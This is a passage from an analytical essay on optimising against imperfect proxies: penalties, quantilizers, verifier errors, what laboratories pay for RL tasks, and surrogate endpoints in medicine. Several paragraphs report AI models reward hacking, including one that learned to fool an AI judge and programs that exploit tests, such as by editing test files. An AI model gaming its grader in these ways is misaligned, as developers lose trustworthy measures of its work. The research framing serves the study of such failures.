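| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on choices | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
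| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, so a perfect measure would have added little. In the pandemic task, the penalty achieved only 16%. The proxy there omitted political cost, and staying close to the starting policy prevented disaster but gave the agent no information about how to reduce that cost.

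These results somewhat overstate the benefit of restraint, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method. Penalising changes in situations rather than choices seems to matter more than using χ² rather than KL. A KL penalty on situations scored −10.24 in the pandemic task, slightly better than χ², and −48.9 in the glucose task, slightly worse.

Other methods penalise signs of an unreliable reward instead of distance from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues discourage the model from settling where a small change to the model would sharply change its reward. They reason that if true quality changes gradually, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool an AI judge and its true reward collapsed, but adding their penalty to the same training prevented this. They have not shown that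 the penalty keeps a model out of broad, flat regions where the reward is wrong, and a reward model's general bias towards long answers might be an error of that kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n by subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the model typically writes.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits harm without any estimate of the proxy's accuracy. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected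 harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose a firm asks a system for investment plans like those its staff would write, and ranks them by forecast profit. Forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000, and they are accurate except that one plan in 10,000 would also cause $10 million of damage that the forecast leaves out. A random plan then has an expected harm of $1,000. The worst case for a quantilizer is that all the harmful plans have the highest forecasts:

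| Choice of plan | Gain in forecast profit | Worst-case expected harm | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Top 10% | $35,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Top 1% | $53,000 | $100,000 | −$47,000 |
| Top 0.1% | $67,000 | $1,000,000 | −$933,000 |

The harm limit grows tenfold with each row, while the gain grows slowly, so mild selection gives the best guarantee. A system that always chose the plan with the highest forecast might choose a harmful one every time.

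Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. The best of 100 plans scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1%, and both limit harm to 100 times the baseline. This fits Taylor's proof that no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for the guarantee. It holds however much harm a single action can do, as long as the average harm under the trusted distribution is small. But the benefits that the proxy leaves out must have an upper limit. Otherwise the trusted distribution might look harmless only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and selection could keep the harms and lose the benefits. If neither the harms nor the benefits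 have a limit, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution comes with a guarantee.

Quantilizers also do badly when they act repeatedly. If three choices are harmful only in combination, picking each from the top 10% can make that combination 1,000 times as likely.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. They did better in all three than a system that fully optimised the proxy, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one, where a simulated robot learned to hop. In the pinball task, the only one to which the theory's guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

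The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human text as the trusted distribution. It points out that selecting the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples and yields only log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation, or 6.6 bits for 100 samples. A bigger model might be a more efficient way to get the same ability. The distribution may also be untrustworthy, since a model of human text can imitate people with bad intentions, and stricter selection might favour those imitations.

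### How much optimisation is best

Marklund and colleagues prove their catastrophe theorem for an agent that maximises a proxy without restraint. They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, for an agent with a KL penalty. This agent starts with an even mixture of the policies that would look best to someone with no information about the environment or the true reward. It then shifts towards those the proxy favours, and the penalty limits how far it shifts. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy conveying no more than that many bits can raise expected true reward above that of the starting mixture, given the right level of optimisation pressure. The law requires that some of the policies in the mixture sometimes turn out better than others.

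Under the conditions of the catastrophe theorem, the right amount of optimisation is better than either none or an unlimited amount. This result shows only what is possible, not whether a given proxy will help, how large the gain would be, or how to find the right amount.

Marklund and colleagues see early stopping and penalties as ways of limiting an agent's capabilities, which also limits the good it can do. People might want an advanced system to find a cure that no human has thought of, and a policy close to what people already do is unlikely to find it. Their alternative is an agent that keeps learning what people want, which requires continued spending on measurement.

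### What restraint needs to know

Optimising less requires no new labels for training, but choosing how much to restrain optimisation requires some knowledge of the true objective. Too much restraint can make the results much worse. In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, reducing the KL penalty to a fiftieth of its original weight roughly tripled the peak gold rating.

If ρ is about 0.8, judging only 400 outputs of the starting model is enough to estimate ρ to within about 0.04. But a sample this small will probably miss rare hacks that training might later make common.

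Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more basic limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of program, A and B, and one solves the task while the other exploits the tests. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever one is the exploit, so the entire training record is also the same. An adjustment that makes B rarer without making A rarer is right if B is the exploit and wrong if A is. Therefore, no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. This includes KL penalties, which limit how far a model moves but not whether it moves towards A or B.

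The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* does not contradict this, because ρ is information about the true objective that comes from outside the training record. Developers usually have other outside information, such as knowing that editing a test file is cheating. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but optimising less can still work well in particular cases.

Moya and colleagues avoid the limit by auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while the verifier's reward rose, and the audits reversed the decline. Auditing is a form of better measurement, and it can separate A from B without a new verifier for every answer.

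### When a better proxy invites harder optimisation

A developer with a more accurate proxy has a reason to optimise it harder, which may use up the safety margin that the added accuracy created. Formulas for limiting optimisation also prescribe a weaker limit when the proxy is more accurate. *Correlated Proxies*, for example, recommends a penalty weight proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the weight by about half.

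In the investment example, suppose a new check removes nine-tenths of the harmful plans before selection. If the firm still picks from the top 10%, the worst-case expected harm falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and the guaranteed net gain rises from $25,000 to $34,000. But the firm can now raise the guaranteed gain to $43,000 by picking from the top 1%, which brings the worst-case expected harm back to $10,000. The check is still worth $18,000 per decision, but all of that is profit, and if the harm falls on outsiders, they are no better off than before the check.

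They can also end up worse off if the firm overestimates the check. Suppose the check removes nine-tenths of the harmful plans of a familiar kind, but that kind makes up only half of the total. Picking from the top 1% now has a worst-case expected harm of $55,000, more than five times the original figure. An improvement that raises ρ without removing the exploitable errors can have the same effect, because the developer sees the higher correlation and relaxes the penalty.

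The obvious answer is to improve the proxy and keep the amount of optimisation the same. This often loses little of the benefit of the better proxy. In the overoptimisation formulas for learned reward models, a slightly better model provides nearly all its benefit at the old stopping point. In the investment example, however, keeping the old amount of optimisation loses half the benefit.

Competition makes that sacrifice harder. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) summarises formal models of AI races in which the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even when it raises the chance of harm. In the paper's experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. People's choices in an idealised game are only weak evidence about companies,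 but a developer that holds back while its rivals continue faces a similar choice.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) also models what it calls a safety tax. Firms divide their resources between performance and safety, and higher performance can make the same level of safety more expensive. For example, if each 1% increase in performance lowers safety by 0.5%, doubling performance reduces safety by 29% unless the firm spends more on it. If a better proxy let a firm double its model's performance, the firm would then have to spend more on safety to keep the risk the same.

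## How much a training run should spend on measurement

To get more from training than restraint can offer, a developer has to buy better tasks as well as more computing time. A training task usually consists of an instruction, an environment for the model to work in (such as a code project or a copy of a website) and a grader that scores each attempt. The price of a task therefore covers more than measurement, but it is the closest thing AI training has to a market price for measurement.

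### The case for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should spend heavily on each task. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for reinforcement learning and sells them to the leading laboratories, so it gains if the laboratories agree. The argument has four steps:

1. A fixed budget buys either many cheap tasks or fewer hand-made ones. Cheap tasks, such as those that a program generates, vary less and have weaker reward signals.
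2. Training on a task uses a lot of compute, and a poor task wastes much of it.
3. Tasks and compute are complements, so a great deal of one is of little use without the other.
4. Spending on each task should therefore rise in proportion to the compute that the developer uses on it.

For the second step, Erdil and colleagues estimate the compute from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model, which was then $15 per million output tokens. They treat this as the opportunity cost, because xAI could have sold the same compute to customers. In their experience, attempts at frontier training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. The length was growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the cost is

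500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task in each training run.

If developers use each task in five runs, they spend $2,400 on compute for it over its lifetime. Buying a $100 task instead of a $500 one would then save $400 but put that $2,400 at risk. With the August 2025 figure of 100,000 tokens, lifetime compute is $480, and Erdil and colleagues already thought it inefficient to pay much less than about $500 per task. They predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

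The $2,400 figure depends on the price of tokens. Grok 4.7 costs $6 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*), which would lower the figure to $960. The token price is the true opportunity cost only if the company could sell the extra output. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, put the compute for a hard software task at only $10 to $1,000, and noted in the comments that customers can easily pay three times what the compute costs the company. Removing a threefold markup would reduce the $2,400 to $800.

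Compute per task may not keep rising either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so compute per task would probably fall if developers kept the same tasks. The argument assumes that developers will keep moving to longer and harder tasks as models improve, as they have so far.

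### From complements to proportions

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because whether spending should rise in proportion depends on how quickly extra spending on a task stops helping.

One common assumption in economics does support the conclusion. Suppose a developer spends m dollars on a task and C dollars on the compute used on it, and the value of training is m^a × C^b (a Cobb–Douglas function). For any total budget, the best split has m/C = a/b. If a is a tenth of b, the developer should pay $240 for a task that uses $2,400 of compute, and $2,400 for one that uses $24,000. The ratio stays fixed, but it could be 1% or 100% instead of 10%, and Erdil and colleagues do not estimate it.

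Other assumptions give a different answer. As an illustration, suppose a bad task wastes all its compute, and the useful share is 1 − e^(−m/500). The first $500 makes 63% of the compute useful, and the next $500 adds another 23 percentage points. If useful compute is worth what it cost, the developer should choose m to maximise

C × (1 − e^(−m/500)) − m,

which gives m = 500 ln(C/500). With $2,400 of compute, the results are:

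| Spent on the task | Useful compute | Useful compute minus task cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $435 | $335 |
| $200 | $791 | $591 |
| $784 (the best amount) | $1,900 | $1,116 |
| $2,000 | $2,356 | $356 |
| $2,400 | $2,380 | −$20 |

Here, $100 is too little to spend on a task, and matching the cost of compute is too much. With $24,000 of compute, the best amount is about $1,940. Increasing compute tenfold, from $2,400 to $24,000, justifies only two and a half times the spending on the task, so the best ratio of task spending to compute falls from 33% to 8%.

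The 500 in this formula is invented, but with any number in its place, the best amount to spend on measurement never exceeds 37% of C as long as useful compute is worth only what it cost. Spending more would make sense only if useful compute is worth much more than it costs, as it may be for a company that expects large profits from a better model. If it is worth three times its cost, the best amount for a $2,400 task rises to about $1,330.

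The result also depends on why compute per task rises. If the developer makes more attempts at the same task, the 500 need not change, and the best spending grows slowly. If the tasks themselves get longer, a good grader for each one probably costs more too. Raising both C and the 500 tenfold gives a best amount of about $7,800, again a third of the compute. Erdil and colleagues expect compute to grow because attempts get longer, which supports their conclusion better than the word "complements" does alone. The conclusion would be wrong for a laboratory that only reused its old tasks more often.

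### What laboratories pay

In January 2026, Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups, new laboratories and frontier laboratories. Kourabi and Patel described the same market that month in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) and Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (November 2026), an article on Chinese data companies, add prices for the labour and data used in training.

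| Item | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | January 2026 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | January 2026 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 | January 2026 |
| One hour of a civil rights lawyer's work | $400 | October 2026 |
| Chinese record of user behaviour | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | November 2026 |
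| Chinese record of a complete workflow | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | November 2026 |

The Chinese prices are for records of people using software, not for tasks with graders. The prices of environments and tasks also overlap. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks, and if it supports 200, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a shared licence. A laboratory that buys exclusive rights therefore spends most of the price on keeping the task from its rivals, which does not make the grader more accurate.

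Buyers wanted robustness to reward hacking above all, even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. One founder said that checking a grader for this robustness takes "many many iterations".

A grader's small error rate matters more on hard tasks. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, so that it has some successes to learn from. If the pass rate is 2% and the grader also accepts 1% of failed attempts, about a third of all rewards go to failures. If the model can trigger the error on purpose, training starts by rewarding one cheat for every two honest solutions, and cheating is probably easier to repeat.

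Even random grading errors can be expensive at such low pass rates, because they reduce the information each attempt buys. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. An attempt of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50, so each bit costs at least that much even with a perfect grader. If the grader accepts 1% of failures at random, its grades carry about 19% less information about success when the pass rate is 2%, but only 4% less when it is 50%. At the 2% pass rate, Rad and colleagues' J/σ formula for verifier noise gives almost the same loss, 18%.

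If the value of compute were proportional to this information, removing the 1% error would be worth about $460 on a hard task with $2,400 of compute, and about $100 on the easier one. These figures are rough, because models may not learn everything they could from the grades. But they suggest that a developer with a limited grading budget should spend it on tasks the model rarely passes.

### Why spending stays below compute

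Laboratories spend far less on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second, although they come from different companies and Anthropic's figure was only a plan.

Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a lower estimate for Anthropic, on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year, and projects that laboratories' total spending will likely grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic's spending started at $50 million and grew at the same rate, it would reach $150 million to $250 million, well short of $1 billion. Wing VC has a stake in this market because it led an investment round in Bespoke Labs, which builds RL environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke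 Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

Greenblatt accepts the principle behind the Mechanize argument, writing that it could be reasonable to spend within the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the compute for training with it. He calculated that a company with $1 billion to spend could buy a million environments at $1,000 each. But in the discussion under the post, he expected actual spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute, because there is already an industrial process for buying more compute but none for quickly making many more good environments. He thought Erdil and colleagues had overstated how much would be spent on the average environment in a year's time by a factor of ten or more.

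The interviews support his explanation. Founders and researchers told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that their work was hard to check. One founder's revenue was limited only by how fast the company could produce tasks of the required quality. When supply is limited this way, a laboratory may spend 5% of its compute budget on tasks even though it would buy more if it could, so the low ratio is weak evidence that better tasks are worth little.

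Raising the budget quickly can also lower the quality. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The suppliers labelled the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with poor material. The m in the earlier formula must count only the money that reaches the person doing the checking, and little of this order's money did. Large Chinese buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data to measure its benefit, and permanently drop the suppliers that fail.

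Automatically generated tasks are a cheaper alternative to hand-made ones. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that began with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and kept 21,336 tasks whose tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. At $2,000 each, that many hand-made tasks would have cost $49 million. Tests that pass the pipeline's filter can still accept bad repairs or reject good ones. Human checking doesn't always prevent such faults. People had screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but Huxiu reports that a check of 138 of them found serious faults in 59.4%, and that OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark.

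### Whether the forecast held

The year Erdil and colleagues considered ended in August 2026. According to the interviews, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 in January 2026, five months into that year. That is below "a few thousand dollars" but well above the cost of a simple generated task. Greenblatt's correction would imply a few hundred dollars for the average environment. His figure may well be closer for the average task, because the interviews give only a range for purchased tasks and laboratories also use many cheap automated ones.

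The figures from later in 2026 cover hours, records and total revenue, but not the price per graded task. They show that demand for expert work has grown. Mercor, which supplies experts and training data to laboratories, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About two-thirds of its revenue goes to the experts. At that share, a task that took five hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost the laboratory about $3,000. The forecast is therefore plausible for tasks that need several hours from highly paid professionals, though most experts probably earn less.

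The broader prediction was that spending on tasks and compute would rise together. Model companies provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue, or roughly $560 million. In the same six months, Anthropic alone had compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's sales to all model companies equaled about 6% of that total, though the total does not separate training from serving customers, and Mercor is only one of several large suppliers.

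Chinese laboratories spend less. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments. Huxiu puts the whole Chinese budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. The estimates are hard to reconcile unless they define the market differently.

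The direction of the forecast was right, since laboratories are paying for more expert work and still reject graders that models can fool. The predicted price was probably too high for the typical task, and there is little sign that spending on tasks has caught up with spending on compute.

### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

The right amount to spend also depends on whether a better grader makes the model learn faster or lets it learn more in the end. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide a way to separate the two. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that a model's pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

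R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others, such as changes to advantage normalisation, mainly changed the speed. The experiments varied the training method and not the accuracy of the grader, so the curve provides a framework for the question, but answering it requires other experiments.

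Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. One improvement to the grader halves C_mid, while another raises the ceiling to 70% without changing C_mid.

| GPU-hours | Old grader | Faster learning | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| 30,000 | 50.0% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| No limit | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

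Faster learning is worth no more than the compute it saves, because the developer could get the same result by training for longer. Halving C_mid halves the compute needed for any result, so it is worth at most $1,200 on a task that uses $2,400 of compute. This value rises with the amount of compute per task, as in the Mechanize argument, and falls as compute gets cheaper.

A higher ceiling has no such limit. A developer with the old grader would need 150,000 GPU-hours instead of 30,000 to match the 57.5% in the third column, and could not match the 65.5% in that column with any amount of compute. The value of the improvement then depends on what the better model can earn or do, and it grows with the length of the training run.

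Evidence on verifier noise suggests that random errors mostly affect the speed of training. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, raising J (the verifier's rate of accepting right answers minus its rate of accepting wrong ones) from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about 11% of the training steps if nothing else changes, or roughly $270 on a $2,400 task. Few developers would pay $500 more per task for that saving. With a KL penalty, the same errors can also lower the best performance that training can reach.

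Exploitable grading errors affect how good a model can get and can eventually make it worse than when it started, as in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. In those experiments, with a perfect grader on every tenth step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. If that result carries over to larger tasks, a laboratory could avoid much of the loss by using a highly accurate grader on a few steps and a cheap one on the rest. Gao and colleagues found a similar benefit from better measurement with learned reward models, where larger ones raised the peak of true reward.

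Most comparisons of data quality cannot separate faster learning from a higher ceiling, because they report results after a single amount of training. The gains from correcting faulty database examples in Zhu and Kang's experiment could reflect either or both. Mercor's own figures, which EconoTimes reports, have the same limitation. After training on 1,928 tasks by specialists, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters improved from 16.11% to 27.29% on 480 separate tasks. At January 2026 prices, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Without a second model trained on cheaper tasks, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the quality of the tasks.

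The length of the test can therefore decide which supplier wins. In the table, a trial of 10,000 GPU-hours favours the grader that speeds up learning, while a full run of 100,000 favours the one that raises the ceiling by more than seven points. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method which looks better with little compute can be worse with a lot. Chinese buyers who compare suppliers in short trials risk choosing the wrong one. They could reduce that risk by measuring each supplier at several lengths of training and fitting a curve to the results.

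## What better measures have been worth in medicine, hiring and advertising

We can learn little about the value of a better grader from the prices that AI laboratories pay for graded tasks. Drug companies, employers and advertisers have relied on proxies for much longer, and researchers in all three fields have estimated what better proxies are worth. Most of the estimates are large, but most also depend on at least one number that nobody has measured well.

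### Validity against volume in drug discovery

A drug company tests many compounds in the laboratory, some of those in animals, and a few in people. Every test before the human trials is a proxy for how well a compound would work as a medicine. Between 1950 and 2010, many of these tests became far cheaper and faster, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that even a small fall in the validity of the tests could have cancelled the gains in speed.

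In their model, every compound has a test score and a clinical value, which are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. The company develops the compounds that score above one threshold, and a compound succeeds if its clinical value is above another. The hit rate is the share of developed compounds that succeed. A company can raise it with a more valid test or a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold means testing more compounds. If one in 10,000 passes, the company has to test about 10,000 for each one it develops.

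Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the hit rate more than testing ten times as many compounds. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) give an example in which one compound in 1,000 would work in patients and the company develops the top one in 10,000. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the hit rate from 5% to 10%. With ρ still at 0.4, the company would need to test about 40 times as many compounds for the same improvement. The reason is the same as in best-of-n selection, where the gain is proportional to ρ but grows very slowly with the number of candidates. Testing more compounds matters more when ρ is already high and successes are very rare.

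Companies can also use several weaker tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley compare such sequences for a case in which one compound in ten would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. All the tests correlate equally with one another and with the outcome. The last two columns here follow from the same model:

| Correlation | Tests in a row | Compounds screened per success | Good compounds kept | Hit rate |
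|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 | 30% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 | 14% | 66% |

A perfect test would need ten compounds per success. The hit rates are similar in all three rows, but the weaker tests achieve theirs by rejecting most of the good compounds. If good compounds are scarce, losing them matters more than the cost of the extra screening.

Adding another test can lower the hit rate if the new test correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. Researchers who call a new test valid because it matches an old one may therefore be adding cost and making their choices worse.

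### From correlations to dollars

Scannell and colleagues estimated the dollar value of validity by treating all the research before the first human trials as one large test. They took a typical large company's research costs from earlier work and set the profit per approved drug so that research earned a return of 11%. Under these assumptions, an increase of 0.1 in validity was worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that entered human trials, nearly as much as doubling the profit on every approved drug. Bringing one drug to human trials costs about $100 million, including the failures along the way.

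Their main historical example is antibacterial drugs. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk discovered Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug, after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. Around 2000, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Many compounds that act on an isolated protein cannot get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumps them out. In the model, the best of 200 compounds under a test with a ρ of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million under a test with a ρ of 0.2. By the selection formula, the expected clinical values are 2.2 standard deviations above average for the first compound and 1.1 for the second.

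But nobody measured those two correlations. Scannell and colleagues chose them to show that better tests could explain the difference. They also note that the later screens looked for drugs effective against many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and used compound collections poorly suited to the search. The example makes it plausible that screening more compounds cannot make up for a bad test, but it does not confirm how much 0.1 of validity is worth.

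Measuring validity directly is rarely possible in this field. A company would have to give patients a representative set of compounds, including those that had failed earlier tests. In practice, patients receive only compounds that passed, so nobody learns how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Even with a representative set, a company would need hundreds of compounds to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. The dollar estimates therefore describe what an extra 0.1 of validity would be worth to a company that had it, but not which tests provide it or at what cost. Scannell has a commercial interest in the subject because his consultancy's clients include firms that sell screening and disease models.

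A rough judgement of validity may still be worth paying for. Scannell and colleagues describe a checklist for judging how closely an animal model resembles a human disease. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the checklist, then a week or two to evaluate each model. If using the better of two models rather than the worse one is worth $50 million per drug, and the evaluation raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to 60%, the evaluation is worth $5 million per drug, far more than the expert's time would cost.

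Some evidence suggests that such judgements can work. Drug projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetics supports the choice of target. This comparison is observational, so the projects may differ in other ways, but it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

### Research lost for want of a quick measure

A trial in people can measure the true objective, such as longer life, but may take many years. In the United States a patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for it long before they can sell the drug. A long trial therefore uses up much of the time the company has to sell without competition. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one for early-stage disease took 18 years.

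A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, estimate what patients lose when no good surrogate is available. They use blood cancers as the comparison because regulators have long accepted blood cell counts and bone marrow measures as evidence that a treatment works. Surrogates supported 92% of drug approvals for these cancers and 53% for other cancers.

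Among cancers other than blood cancers, types with longer survival attracted fewer trials. Blood cancers did not follow this pattern. They had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and patients benefited. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more in blood cancers than in other cancers among types whose patients had initially lived longer, and by similar amounts among types that had initially been very deadly.

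Budish and colleagues calculated what would have happened if other cancers had followed the blood-cancer trend:

1. The share of patients surviving five years would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average.
2. In their data, raising that share from 0 to 100% corresponds to 8.1 more years of life, so each patient would have gained 0.132 × 8.1 = 1.07 years.
3. Across all the US patients diagnosed in 2003, the gain would have been about 890,000 life-years.
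4. At $100,000 per life-year, this is worth $89 billion for one year's patients.

If later patients lose as much, and their number grows by 1% a year, the total at a 5% discount rate is $89 billion / (0.05 − 0.01), or $2.2 trillion.

Budish and colleagues call the estimate "rough at best", and its 95% confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion per yearly group of patients. It assumes that treatment of blood cancers would have improved as much as treatment of other cancers if their trials had been equally long. Progress was similar for the deadliest types of both, which supports this assumption, but the data would look the same if slower blood cancers were simply easier to treat than other slow cancers. The estimate also counts only life-years and doesn't subtract the cost of the extra research and treatment. But even $7 billion would pay for a great deal of work on finding and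 checking endpoints.

### A surrogate that raised deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, shows the danger of using a surrogate before checking it. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to prevent deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial of 1,498 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Of these, 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from rhythm disturbances were 3.6 times as common. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats.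 A second trial, of a third drug, also ended early, in 1992, after more patients died in the group that took it.

Extra heartbeats can predict well which patients will die but poorly which drugs will save them. The drugs removed the extra beats but could cause fatal rhythm disturbances, which the count of extra beats did not capture. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. For a company or regulator choosing between treatments, the relevant validity is the proxy's correlation with the outcome across treatments, which a study that observes only untreated patients cannot measure.

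Validating a surrogate requires a set of randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, so that researchers can check whether the treatments that improved one also improved the other. Many surrogates in use lack this evidence. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published an analysis combining such trials. Of the other 15, only three had consistently strong associations with patients' outcomes. UCSF's *Study methods make the drug pipeline, and the methods are lacking* reports that about two-thirds of cancer drugs approved between 1992 and 2019 were approved on the basis of surrogates, and that only a third of those have since been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Some of the rest may also work.

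A surrogate can also be valid in one disease but not in another. The time before a tumour grows or spreads predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, where regulators used it to approve a drug and later withdrew the approval. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made the opposite mistake with CAST by extending its result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

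The $89 billion estimate by Budish and colleagues is consistent with CAST, because it concerns a surrogate that doctors had good reason to trust, in diseases where survival did improve. But CAST shows that a quick but invalid measure can have a negative value. The $89 billion is therefore the value of a valid measure, and much of that return comes from checking that the measure is valid.

Checking a proxy is slow, and companies have little reason to pay for it because competitors can use the results too. The Institute for Progress describes an effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. It began in 2013 and won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration only in December 2025, although the necessary trials had already measured bone density. In heart disease, a publicly funded study in Framingham identified blood pressure and cholesterol as risk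 factors. Later trials confirmed their value, and most of the main drugs for preventing heart disease reached the market on evidence that they lowered one or the other.

### Choosing whom to hire

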